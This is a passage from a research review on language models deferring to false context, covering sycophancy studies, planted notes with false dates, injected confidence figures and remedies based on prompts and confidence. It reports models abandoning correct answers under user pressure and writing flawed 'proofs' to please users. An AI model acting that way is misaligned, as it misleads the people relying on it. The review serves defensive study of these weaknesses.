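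They then added a sentence in favour of the wrong option. A model's *margin* is its log-odds for the correct option over the wrong one, and the *push* is the amount by which the added sentence lowers that margin. The model flips to the wrong option when the push is greater than its starting margin, so a model with a large starting margin can keep its answer even if its push is larger than that of a model that flips.

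All the claims came from the user or from people the user cited, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models treat documents. An expert's opinion flipped 55% of answers on average, and a random person's testimonial flipped 46%. The user's own opinion flipped 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when very sure. Describing the user, for example as a professor or a child, without endorsing an answer flipped fewer than 1%.

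De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. They scored each model by its flip rate under the type of pressure that flipped it most often. The instruction-tuned version was more robust in 17 pairs. Of the six exceptions, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B. The advantage was statistically clear only above 7 billion parameters. Among the smaller models, instruction tuning raised the worst flip rate by a median of 42 points when it hurt and lowered it by a median of only 9 when it helped.

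Margin and push help explain this pattern. The table shows the median change, in logits, from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Positive numbers favour the correct answer.

| Change with size | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Larger margin before pressure | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Smaller push from the claim | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin after pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |

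Larger base models preferred the true answer by a wider margin, but injected claims also shifted their preferences slightly more. Among answers with similar margins, the base models' flip rates showed no clear trend with size. Larger instruction-tuned models had much wider margins, and injected claims shifted their preferences less, so their flip rates fell.

At a given size, instruction tuning reduced flips mainly by increasing the margin. On the same questions, the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3% and the median margin rose by 10.75 logits. Tuning didn't detectably reduce the push from a false claim relative to each model's usual spread of margins. A large margin would also make a wrong answer harder to correct, but the study didn't measure this because it used only questions that the models could answer. The paired comparisons also used only 87 distinct questions.

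### What each training stage adds

Yao and colleagues used similar measures to follow models through post-training. This process often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example responses, and continues with preference training. The study covered 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including base models, intermediate stages and final releases. A single sentence before the question suggested a wrong option and attributed it to a source such as a user, a professor, a stranger or a note left on a desk.

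The base models already ranked these sources much as the released models did. The researchers chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked each on four question sets. The base model and its released version agreed on which source ranked higher in 196 of 200 cases. In base models, the strongest and weakest sentences differed by only a logit or two. Post-training widened the differences several-fold in three model families but not in Llama-3.1.

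Post-training also made the models much firmer in their answers, increasing their lead for the preferred answer by a factor of 2 to 20. Because accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, much of this increase didn't come from the models knowing more. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy.

The tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects mostly appeared after base training. In the test, the user replied to a model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Questions were sorted into five groups by how firmly the model had held its answer. The three base models that could be tested gave up at most 20% of their answers in nearly every group. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

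No single training stage was responsible for models giving in to users. Tülu-3, an open model built on Llama-3.1, gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, also an open model, the rate rose at every stage. These results count against the idea that preference training alone causes the behavior.

The timing of a claim mattered more than its wording. The post-trained models followed "I think the answer is" and a wrong option on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. In several of these models, holding an answer firmly no longer gave much protection against the wrong claim.

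Yao and colleagues repeated some tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Increasing size did little to make base models hold to their answers more firmly. With a plain prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model favored its answers by a smaller margin than the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version (3.5 logits against 5.0). The influence of a user's claim also did not shrink as models grew.

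Larger models were better at telling sources apart. The user's opinion moved the smallest Qwen2.5 base model half a logit more than a professor's did, but moved the largest half a logit less. In the chat format, information that a source was usually wrong reduced that source's effect by 0.2 logits in the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and by 3.6 to 4.3 logits in the larger ones.

These results partly conflict with those of De Marez and colleagues, who found that larger base models had larger margins and larger instruction-tuned models were harder to sway. The model sizes tested may explain some of the difference. De Marez and colleagues' smallest models had 0.3 billion parameters, while Yao and colleagues started at 7 billion, so much of the improvement may come below 7 billion.

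### An earlier finding that size increases sycophancy

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM agreed more often with users who had revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model.

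These questions had no correct answers, so a larger model had no additional knowledge to set against the user's view. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion, and that instruction tuning blurred the difference between an opinion and an instruction.

Instruction-tuned PaLM models were also tested on facts, using absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all of the models rejected these sums when asked directly, but models of every size tended to agree with them once a user described as a mathematics professor endorsed them. Preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy.

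### Notes and documents

Most of this evidence comes from bare sentences and users' claims, but *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied text that a system might insert itself. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were given a current calendar entry and an outdated note from memory. For example, the entry might put a meeting in Room B while the note put it in Room A. Both were in the prompt, so the models had to choose between two texts rather than between a text and what they had learned in training.

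The note had four versions, each meant to be more plausible than the last, for example by looking more recent. The table shows how often each model acted on the outdated note.

| Version of the note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slightly more plausible | 48% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| More plausible still | 43% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| Most plausible | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

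The larger models were better at rejecting weak notes but more easily misled by strong ones. In a separate test of individual features, a newer date increased reliance on the note by 26 points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry was enough to increase reliance. The larger models read the dates correctly and acted on them. Placing the note first raised reliance by 22 points in the smallest model but lowered it by 11 in the largest.

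A later date is normally a good reason to prefer one note over another, so some of this isn't deference by the Bayesian standard. The 8-billion-parameter model's conclusion was sensible given the date, but the date was false. Relying on dates is still a practical weakness, since anyone who can plant a note can also choose its date. Hu and Ramachandran also cite ConflictBank, a 2024 benchmark from Su and colleagues, which found that larger models can be more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

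Holding a fact firmly seems to protect current models less against documents than against users, at least before the model has given its own answer. The models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a contradicting document when it was the only context, however well known the fact was. Well-known facts held up better only after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues found the reverse with users, whose claims the models resisted more before answering than after. One possible reason is that post-training may have taught models to give way when a user objects to their answer, whereas a document is not a reply to that answer.

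Training choices may matter more than size among the leading models. Of the five models that Luo and colleagues tested, GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often when a document contradicted them. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the open models, and it also came last by a wide margin on FakeContext-Bench.

### Reconciling the results

The studies differ in the source of the false claim, the models they tested and the questions they counted.

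| Study | Source of the claim | Models | Questions counted | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kukreja and colleagues | Unattributed sentence or word | Base | All | Less pull from false statements, more from random words |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Unattributed sentence | Base and post-trained | All, with knowledge checked separately | Stored answers kept more often |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | User's theory with worked examples | Base | All | No improvement, perhaps a decline |
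| De Marez and colleagues | Users and people they cite | Base and post-trained | Known answers only | Fewer flips if post-trained, no clear trend if not |
| Yao and colleagues | Users, other people and notes | Base and post-trained | Known answers only | Sources distinguished better, same push from users |
| Hu and Ramachandran | Stored notes | Qwen3 | Correct answer in the prompt | Plain notes rejected, notes with newer dates trusted |
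| Wei and colleagues | Users' opinions | Base and post-trained | Mostly no correct answer | More agreement |

The type of context explains much of the disagreement. A bare false statement comes with no support, so a larger model's extra knowledge can override it. Worked examples and recent dates provide something to reason from, and larger models make more use of both. If this is right, a larger model should be less likely to repeat a careless error from a web page, but at least as likely to repeat a consistent, well-presented falsehood. The evidence about well-presented falsehoods is weaker because it comes mainly from Qwen3 models with at most 14 billion parameters.

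Results for base models don't transfer directly to the products people use. After post-training, an 8-billion-parameter assistant can hold its answers more firmly than a 70-billion-parameter base model. But post-training can also have the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it made Qwen3 models give their stored answer 12.7 points less often when a false statement came first. In Mistral's Ministral-3 family, the instruction-tuned versions gave it 20.9 points more often than the base models, while the versions trained for reasoning gave it 5.0 points less often.

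The choice of questions can create an apparent size effect where none exists. Suppose a small model knows 40 answers out of 100 and a large one knows 80, and that false context makes each of them lose half. Both have a harmful flip rate of 50%, but over all 100 questions the large model looks twice as resistant because it still gives 40 correct answers and the small one gives only 20.

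## Prompts that ask the model to weigh context against its own confidence

The easiest way to reduce deference is to change the model's instructions. This requires no retraining or access to token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. Researchers have tried four kinds of instruction.

- *Permission to overrule* lets the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents contradict it.
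- *General scepticism* warns the model that documents may be wrong or misleading, and asks it to judge them before relying on them.
- *Reliability labels* tell the model how far to trust each text, for example with a score from 0 to 1.
- *Confidence-aware prompting* has the model work out its own answer and how sure it is, and then decide whether the document is good enough to change it.

Only confidence-aware prompting uses the model's confidence. A model that is allowed to overrule documents may do so even when it has little confidence in its own answer.

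### An illustrative prompt

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), which introduced the standard of situated faithfulness, also proposed an early form of this approach, called self-guided confidence reasoning. In this method, the model itself compares its confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the context. Such a prompt could look like the following invented example.

> 1. Answer the question in a few words, without any documents.
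> 2. Give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your answer is correct.
> 3. Read the passage. Which answer does it support? Who wrote it, when, and on what evidence?
> 4. If the passage supports a different answer, decide which answer is more likely to be correct. The surer you were, the stronger the evidence you need to change your answer. Consider whether the facts may have changed since your training.
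> 5. Give your final answer. If the passage disagreed with your first answer, report the disagreement and explain your choice.

The first two steps are better sent as a separate request, before the passage is added to the prompt. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the passage can otherwise influence both the "closed-book" answer and the model's confidence in it.

The Tomb Raider question from Zhou and colleagues, with its passage edited to support "Uncharted", shows how the steps should work. The figures below are invented.

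In the first two steps, the model answers "Tomb Raider" with a confidence of 80%. Suppose it gives "Uncharted" 5%, so its own answer is 16 times as likely. In the third step, it finds that the passage supports "Uncharted" but has no named author and cites nothing. Suppose that passages like this are right 80% of the time, and that half of the wrong ones would name "Uncharted" because it is the obvious rival. By Bayes' rule, the passage multiplies the odds of "Uncharted" against "Tomb Raider" by

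0.80 / (0.20 × 0.5) = 8

"Tomb Raider" is still twice as likely, so the model should keep its answer and report that the passage gave a different one. If the passage came from a source that was right 95% of the time, the multiplier would be 38. "Uncharted" would then be more than twice as likely, and the model should switch, even though the passage is false. A real model would make a rougher comparison, but it should usually reach the same decision.

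The same steps would also lead the model to reject an accurate passage from the weaker source if the correct answer were "Uncharted" and the model still gave "Tomb Raider" 80%.

### Permission to overrule the documents

Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems with prompts that allowed them to overrule the context. Seven were large models accessed online, four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents (models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine). The researchers turned off live search and supplied the original and edited passages themselves, varying whether the answer came near the beginning, middle or end.

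They also varied one clause in the instructions. The "strict" clause told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer concisely "even if the documents appear mistaken". The "soft" clause told it to use the documents when helpful, but to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

Averaged over all systems and positions, the misleading rate (the share of known answers replaced by the planted one) was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher under the strict clause, depending on the question set. The next table shows the group averages on the TriviaQA question set with the wrong answer near the beginning of the passage.

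| Systems | Soft clause | Strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Large models accessed online | 8.6% | 20.3% |
| Open models, 7–9 billion parameters | 22.9% | 34.5% |
| Search agents | 36.9% | 47.7% |

In every group, models gave the planted answer 11 or 12 percentage points less often with the soft clause than with the strict one. The relative reduction was 58% for the large models, 34% for the small open models and 23% for the search agents, which still adopted more than a third of the planted answers. Training a model to search may teach it to rely on what it finds, although these agents differ from the other systems in more than their training.

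The direction of the result is unsurprising, since the strict clause is close to an instruction to repeat the document's errors. A model that complies may be following instructions rather than misjudging the evidence, so the rates under the soft clause are the better measure of deference. Because the study had no neutral prompt, it can't show how much of the gap comes from the soft clause reducing errors and how much from the strict clause adding them.

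The difference between the clauses doesn't depend on one exact wording. Zhou and colleagues rewrote both clauses twice and tested them on two models, and the gap stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points. The strict clause also produced more errors in all fifteen systems on medical exam questions, in both English and Chinese.

The position of the wrong answer mattered less. Under the strict clause, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% with the answer near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. In a closer check on two models, the end was again the most harmful position under the strict clause, but there was no clear difference between the beginning and the middle.

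Telling models they may overrule the context would be a poor remedy if it also made them reject accurate passages. A separate run on 500 trivia questions tested whether this happens with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Outcome | Llama, soft | Llama, strict | Qwen, soft | Qwen, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers replaced by the planted one | 50.5% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected by an accurate passage | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

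The soft clause protected many correct answers without detectably reducing beneficial flips. The 95% confidence intervals include reductions of at most 1.0 percentage point in Llama and 1.8 in Qwen. In the main tests, too, accuracy with unedited passages differed between the clauses by an average of less than 2 points in every group of systems and on all three general question sets.

The soft clause blocks few corrections, possibly because it mentions only "well-known facts". A model that is wrong about an obscure question may not treat its answer as well known, so it may still accept the correction. If so, the clause makes the model consider its confidence indirectly, through how familiar a fact is. But the clause leaves most of the problem in place for small models, since both still gave the planted answer to at least half of the questions they knew the answers to.

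### General scepticism

A sceptical prompt requires more judgement from the model, so it may work only if the model knows enough to judge the context. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared such a prompt with a neutral one on six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The sceptical prompt encouraged the model to evaluate the context critically and, if it judged the context "incorrect or misleading", to choose the answer it thought correct.

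The researchers asked a language model to write the false passages in support of a chosen wrong answer. In one passage, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 24 episodes instead of 23. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

When the context contained a single false passage, a sceptical prompt generally improved the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama-3-70B, but sometimes lowered those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Even with the sceptical prompt, the models did worse with the false passage than with no passage.

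Su and colleagues then gave the models ten passages, one to five of which were false. Scepticism helped the stronger models more as the number of false passages rose. Adding ordinary retrieved passages around a single false one made little difference, probably because the false passage had been written to match the question and the others often didn't answer it. Adding passages written to support the correct answer helped consistently.

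The result for Llama-3-8B seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that the same model gave the planted answer less often when it was allowed to overrule the documents. The two studies made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared this permission with an order to follow the documents, and counted only questions the model could already answer. Su and colleagues compared a sceptical prompt with a neutral one and counted every question, including those the model could not answer correctly on its own.

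Telling a model to be sceptical can also make it discount information in the prompt more generally. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy weakened the influence of both users and credible sources. Su and colleagues report that their sceptical prompt preserved performance on clean contexts, but they didn't separately count cases where the context corrected a wrong answer.

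### Comparing the two answers step by step

A prompt can make the model look for disagreement with the context rather than only allow it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step version called Context-Driven Decomposition.

1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from internal knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers and decide whether they conflict.
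4. If they do, identify the premises responsible and check them against established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most factually reliable answer.

This is close to the illustrative prompt above, but the model never states how confident it is, and it gives its "internal" answer with the passage already in its context.

Chen and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to create false versions of 2,250 passages by swapping a name, inserting a logical contradiction, shifting a date or adding distracting evidence. They then tested several prompts on the same model. The "conflict-aware" prompt in the table told the model to use the context but to prioritise more reliable information if the context contradicted well-established knowledge, and to do so without writing out any reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

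| Prompt | Name swap | Contradiction | Date shift | Distractor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Conflict-aware | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Five steps | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The simple instruction accounts for about 70% of the improvement over the standard prompt. The five steps added 8.7 points on name swaps and 7.8 on contradictions, where the error is in a single claim the model can check. On date shifts and distractors, no prompt was clearly better than the standard one.

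Part of the improvement may come from comparing against a weak baseline. The standard prompt instructed the model to answer "based on the context", so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. The same caveat applies to a test in which Chen and colleagues supplied a common misconception as the only passage for each of 500 questions. Accuracy was 15.0% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with the five steps.

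Gemini answered only 43.7% of the name-swap questions correctly without a passage, but 88.0% with a false passage and the five-step prompt, so it can't have reached the higher score just by keeping its closed-book answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained enough evidence to recover the correct answer, and that the automatic scoring may have accepted some partial or hedged answers. Gemini may also have found it easier to spot edits it had made itself. On the same passages, three Claude models improved by only 2.2 to 4.6 points over the standard prompt.

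The five steps had a high cost when the passages were accurate. Accuracy with the original passages was 67.2%, compared with 84.9% for the standard prompt. If p is the share of passages that are false, the five-step prompt is more accurate only when

67.2 · (1 − p) + 78.1 · p > 84.9 · (1 − p) + 63.0 · p

which requires p to be above 54%. Few working systems retrieve false passages that often. Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to study conflicts rather than a general defence, and this calculation supports that view. Their paper gives no score for the conflict-aware instruction on accurate passages, so it may offer a better balance.

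The full prompt also requires about three times as much computation. To reduce this, Chen and colleagues had Gemini rate the probability that each passage contradicted the model's own answer, and used the five steps only when the rating exceeded 0.7. This selected 30% of the false passages and gave an accuracy of 68.5%, one point above the 67.5% expected from choosing 30% at random. The ratings therefore did little to help find the cases that needed the five steps.

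### Labels that state a source's reliability

The system that supplies a text sometimes has information about its reliability that the model may lack. For example, a company could label its audited accounts as more trustworthy than an employee's notes. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested such labels on questions about companies' financial filings.

The injected text in this study described the user's preferences or beliefs, and the researchers wrote it to conflict with the reference answer. They gave this text a reliability score of 0.05 and the relevant financial documents a score of 0.95. As an alternative remedy, they had another language model filter out biased material before the main model read the prompt. The table shows accuracy for six of the eight models.

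| Model | No biased text | Biased text | Biased text, labelled | Biased text, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Labelling restored about four-fifths of the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 had lost and about two-fifths of what GPT-5.2 had lost, but none for GPT-5-Nano. Filtering helped every model and worked at least slightly better than labelling for all but Claude. A label works only if the main model acts on it, whereas filtering removes the text before the main model can rely on it.

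The improvement from labels may partly come from a change in format. Zhao and colleagues describe the labelled text as the result of a tool call, but they compare it with biased text placed directly in the prompt. When the biased text came as a tool result without a label, GPT-5.2 scored 0.79, higher than its score with the label. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.73 in that format, so the label still seems to have helped Claude.

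The labels in this experiment always pointed towards the reference answer, whereas real labels would sometimes be wrong. Even with these labels, a score of 0.05 is questionable in some cases. In one example, a user's team used its own simplified formula to calculate how long Amazon took to pay its suppliers. An assistant that used the team's formula would lose a mark, although that might be the figure the user wanted. It would be better to give the standard figure and mention that the team calculates it differently.

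A system that labels documents also needs to keep the model from mistaking a document's text for its label. The system can base the label on where it found the document, but a planted document could contain a false label, just as a stored note can carry a false date.

### Tests of stated confidence

Most of this evidence is about giving models permission to disagree with the context, not about their confidence. Zhou, Su, Chen and their colleagues did not ask the models how sure they were of their own answers, and Zhao and colleagues supplied a score for the injected text but not for the model's answer. Two other studies tested confidence, but neither used it to decide between a model's closed-book answer and a false document.

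Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove 504 false mathematical statements. They altered problems from 2025 competitions to make plausible but false statements, which an expert checked. A response counted as sycophantic if the model failed to notice the flaw and wrote a "proof" anyway. GPT-5 did this 29.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten models. The false statements came from the user, so this is indirect evidence about how models treat retrieved documents.

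To test whether stated confidence could help, the researchers had two Qwen3 models generate 16 responses to each problem and rate their confidence in each response. They then selected either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated response. The only clear improvement came from selecting the *least* confident response of the larger, 235-billion-parameter model. This reduced its sycophancy rate by 6.4 percentage points, from 65.1%.

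The relationship between confidence and error differed between models. Both Qwen models gave higher confidence ratings to their sycophantic responses, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 usually gave higher ratings to their sound ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratings were almost the same for both. Selecting the more confident answers would therefore reduce sycophancy in some models and increase it in others.

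Petrov and colleagues also measured how well the ratings separated sycophantic responses from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the ratings correctly order two randomly chosen responses, one of each kind. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and the best model reached about 0.75. At that level, a threshold strict enough to remove most false proofs would also remove many good responses. Measures based on token probabilities did even worse on the one model the researchers tried them with.

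Asking for a check worked better than asking for a confidence rating. When the prompt told models to verify the statement before attempting a proof, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell from 70.2% to 36.1%. The smaller Qwen model's rate (4 billion parameters) fell from 55.6% to 43.1% when it repeatedly reviewed and revised its own proof. But much of the gain from the verification prompt came from responses that proved the original, true statement without telling the user that theirs was false. This is a good reason to ask the model explicitly to report any conflict, as the last step of the illustrative prompt does.

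BrokenMath had each model rate its response after reading the false statement and writing the proof, so a persuasive but flawed proof could raise the rating. The negative result on confidence therefore applies mainly to confidence measured at that stage. Confidence in a closed-book answer, measured before the model reads the false claim, might be more useful, but the paper didn't test this.

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the prompt contains confidence figures. They turned eight sets of questions and tasks, in fields from healthcare to programming, into multiple-choice questions and tested eight retrieval methods, most with Llama-3.1-8B. They first calculated a probability for each answer option, then showed the model these figures and asked the question again.

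Showing the model its real figures hardly changed the accuracy of most methods. This is understandable, since the figures came from the model and gave it no new evidence. The exception was RAT, which repeatedly revises its reasoning using newly retrieved text. It became less accurate on almost every set.

The researchers then swapped the highest figure with a lower one, so that the prompt falsely showed the model favouring another option. The documents, question and options stayed the same. Most methods became less accurate and less certain. The main exception was REPLUG, which processes each passage separately and combines the resulting probabilities. Its results barely changed in either test.

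A confidence figure in a prompt is thus another piece of injected context, and the model can defer to it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by planting false figures. Even without an attacker, a system that misreports the model's confidence could make the model's answers worse.

### When a confidence-aware prompt can work

Confidence helps only if it is usually higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, then keeps its high-confidence answers and replaces the rest with the passage's answers. If its confidence is informative, it might be high for 72 of the 80 correct answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. If its confidence is uninformative, it might be high for three-quarters of each group, which is 60 correct answers and 15 wrong ones.

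With accurate passages, the informative version corrects 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reaches 96% accuracy, while the uninformative version corrects 5 and reaches 85%. With false passages, the informative version keeps 72 correct answers and the uninformative version keeps 60. The table compares both versions with always following the passage and always ignoring it.

| Policy | 10% of passages false | 50% of passages false |
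|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | 90% | 50% |
| Always ignore the passage | 80% | 80% |
| Keep confident answers, informative confidence | 93.6% | 84% |
| Keep confident answers, uninformative confidence | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Informative confidence gives the best result whether few of the passages are false or half are. Uninformative confidence gives a worse result than following the passages when few are false, and a worse result than ignoring them when half are. A developer should therefore measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones before relying on this kind of prompt.

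A model that compares its confidence with a source's reliability needs its confidence to match its accuracy, as well as to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that is 99% confident in its correct answers and 95% confident in its wrong ones ranks them well, but it would reject a source that is right 90% of the time even when its own answer is wrong. Post-trained models are at risk of this error because, as Yao and colleagues found, they are much more confident than their accuracy justifies. A system could correct for this by testing the model on questions with known answers and replacing its stated confidence with its measured accuracy at that confidence level.

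The comparison also has to affect the final answer, because a model can carry out a check and then ignore the result. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the model's reasoning. With the five-step prompt, Gemini's accuracy on false passages fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it fell only from 63.7% to 61.1%. Gemini's answers therefore depended much more on its written reasoning with the five-step prompt.

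The same sentence hardly affected the three Claude models, whose relative change in accuracy ranged from a 7% fall to a 3% rise. Their small improvement with the five steps may therefore not come from their written reasoning. But the sentence is also an instruction to trust the context, so Gemini's accuracy may have dropped so much partly because it followed that instruction. And a model that ignores an obviously bad line in its reasoning may just be hard to mislead.

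A cleaner test would change only the stated confidence, for example from 90% to 40%, with the same question and passage. If the answer never changed, the confidence step would be useless. The swapped figures in URAG come close to this test and did affect the answers, although that study wasn't about false passages. A model may act on such a figure even if it is wrong, so the system should take it from the separate closed-book request and keep it where retrieved text can't alter it.

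## Confidence rules, decoding and training

Changing the prompt helps only if the model follows the new instruction. Developers can also use a fixed rule to choose between the closed-book answer and the document's answer, adjust the model's calculations while it writes, or train it further. Most of these alternatives require access to the model's internals, so they suit open models better than commercial ones. They all reduce deference to false text, but some also make the model reject true text.

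### Confidence thresholds

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's *self-answerability*, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it can answer a question without documents. The models they tested replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time when the score was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. The cut-offs were the same for two Llama models and one Qwen model. Ye and colleagues' rule is to trust the model's memory when the score is above 0.7 and examine the context otherwise.

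If a retrieved page credits *Dracula* to Mary Shelley, a model that answers "Bram Stoker" with a confidence score of 0.9 keeps its answer. If the same model names the author of an obscure local history with a score of 0.2, the system uses the page retrieved for that question instead.

The rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, because the model then keeps its answer despite any document that could correct it. It also fails when the facts have changed since training. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final could have a high score for "Argentina" and keep that answer when a page correctly names Spain.

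Ye and colleagues did not separate harmful flips from beneficial ones, so the drop from 42% to 4% doesn't show that the rule is a good one. They also found that cases in which the context had corrected a wrong stored answer tended to have higher scores than cases in which it had misled the model. If many of the corrected cases scored above 0.7, the rule would have blocked those corrections.

The best cut-off also depends on how reliable the source is. If the model's errors and the source's errors are both spread evenly over the wrong answers, then by Bayes' rule the model's answer is more probable only when the model is more likely to be right than the source. A model whose high-scoring answers are right 90% of the time should keep them when they conflict with a website that is right 80% of the time, but defer to a handbook that is right 98% of the time. *ClashEval* (2024) tried a rule that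 avoids a fixed cut-off by comparing the token probabilities of the model's answers with and without the context.

Ye and colleagues' full system combines the score with measures of whether the passage is on topic and whether it is factually consistent, and feeds all three to the model as learned inputs. With this system and a single Google result as context, Llama-3-8B answered 54.8% of questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the best of three rival systems. The evidence on misleading passages is harder to use, because Ye and colleagues label their measure as one where lower is better but count a rise from 19.5 to 61.9 as an improvement.

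#### When a tool should change an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, derive a threshold mathematically. They treat the model's final belief as a blend of its belief before using a tool and the belief that the tool's output supports. In terms of the log-odds of the correct answer,

final = (1 − λ) · before + λ · tool

where λ is the weight on the tool, from 0 to 1. They prove that if the log-odds before are at least as high as the tool's expected log-odds, the best weight is zero. If they are lower, some positive weight helps.

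This formula averages two beliefs, whereas Bayes' rule combines independent evidence. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to an answer, and an independent source that is right 80% of the time gives the same answer. The model's confidence should rise, but averaging would lower it. The theorem therefore applies only to models that average beliefs in this way. A working system also couldn't apply it directly, because that requires knowing which answer is correct.

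The theorem does predict where harm should occur. Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B access to Python and Wikipedia, and used its answer probabilities to estimate the model's initial support for the correct answer and the tool's support for it. Where the model's support exceeded the tool's, 15.2% of cases were harmful flips, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. Part of this gap arises because a model that starts with a wrong answer can't make a harmful flip, and such cases are more common in the second group. Chance also contributes, since a very high probability is more likely to fall than to rise. When the researchers shuffled the changes in probability among questions from the same dataset and of similar difficulty, 10.2% of cases in the first group still fell from above 50% to below it, compared with 15.3% in the real data.

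In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which stated that the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85 is 98,770 and equals the number of ways to choose 3 from 85. After a Python calculation confirmed both facts, the model switched to an option that gave only the number, again with a probability of 0.99.

Measuring confidence after the tool call would not have caught this error. Among wrong answers whose evidence was irrelevant or contradicted them, 98.2% had a final probability of at least 0.8. The researchers' own remedy, CASE, answers each question with and without the tool and compares how concentrated the final probabilities are. They report that it does better than earlier confidence-based methods, but it can still choose a wrong answer when the model is confident in it.

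### Adjusting each token

A threshold makes one choice for the whole answer, while decoding methods change the probabilities of individual tokens as the model writes. *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) does this with several simultaneous runs of the same model.

1. One run uses the ordinary prompt, with the question and all the documents. A context run follows a short extract, chosen because it shares distinctive words with the question. A memory run sees no documents, and averages the results of three differently worded closed-book prompts.
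2. The context and memory runs each draft a short answer. If the drafts differ, the system may output the memory answer at once. To do so, it requires that the three closed-book drafts largely agree and that the memory run finds its own answer at least three times as likely as the context's, after adjusting for length. The ordinary run must also not prefer the context's answer.
3. In all other cases, the system compares the context and memory runs at each token. If their probabilities are similar, it leaves the ordinary run's probabilities alone.
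4. If they differ, it moves the ordinary run's probabilities towards one of the two.

For a candidate token v, the adjusted probability is

p(v) ∝ p_ordinary(v) · (p_context(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

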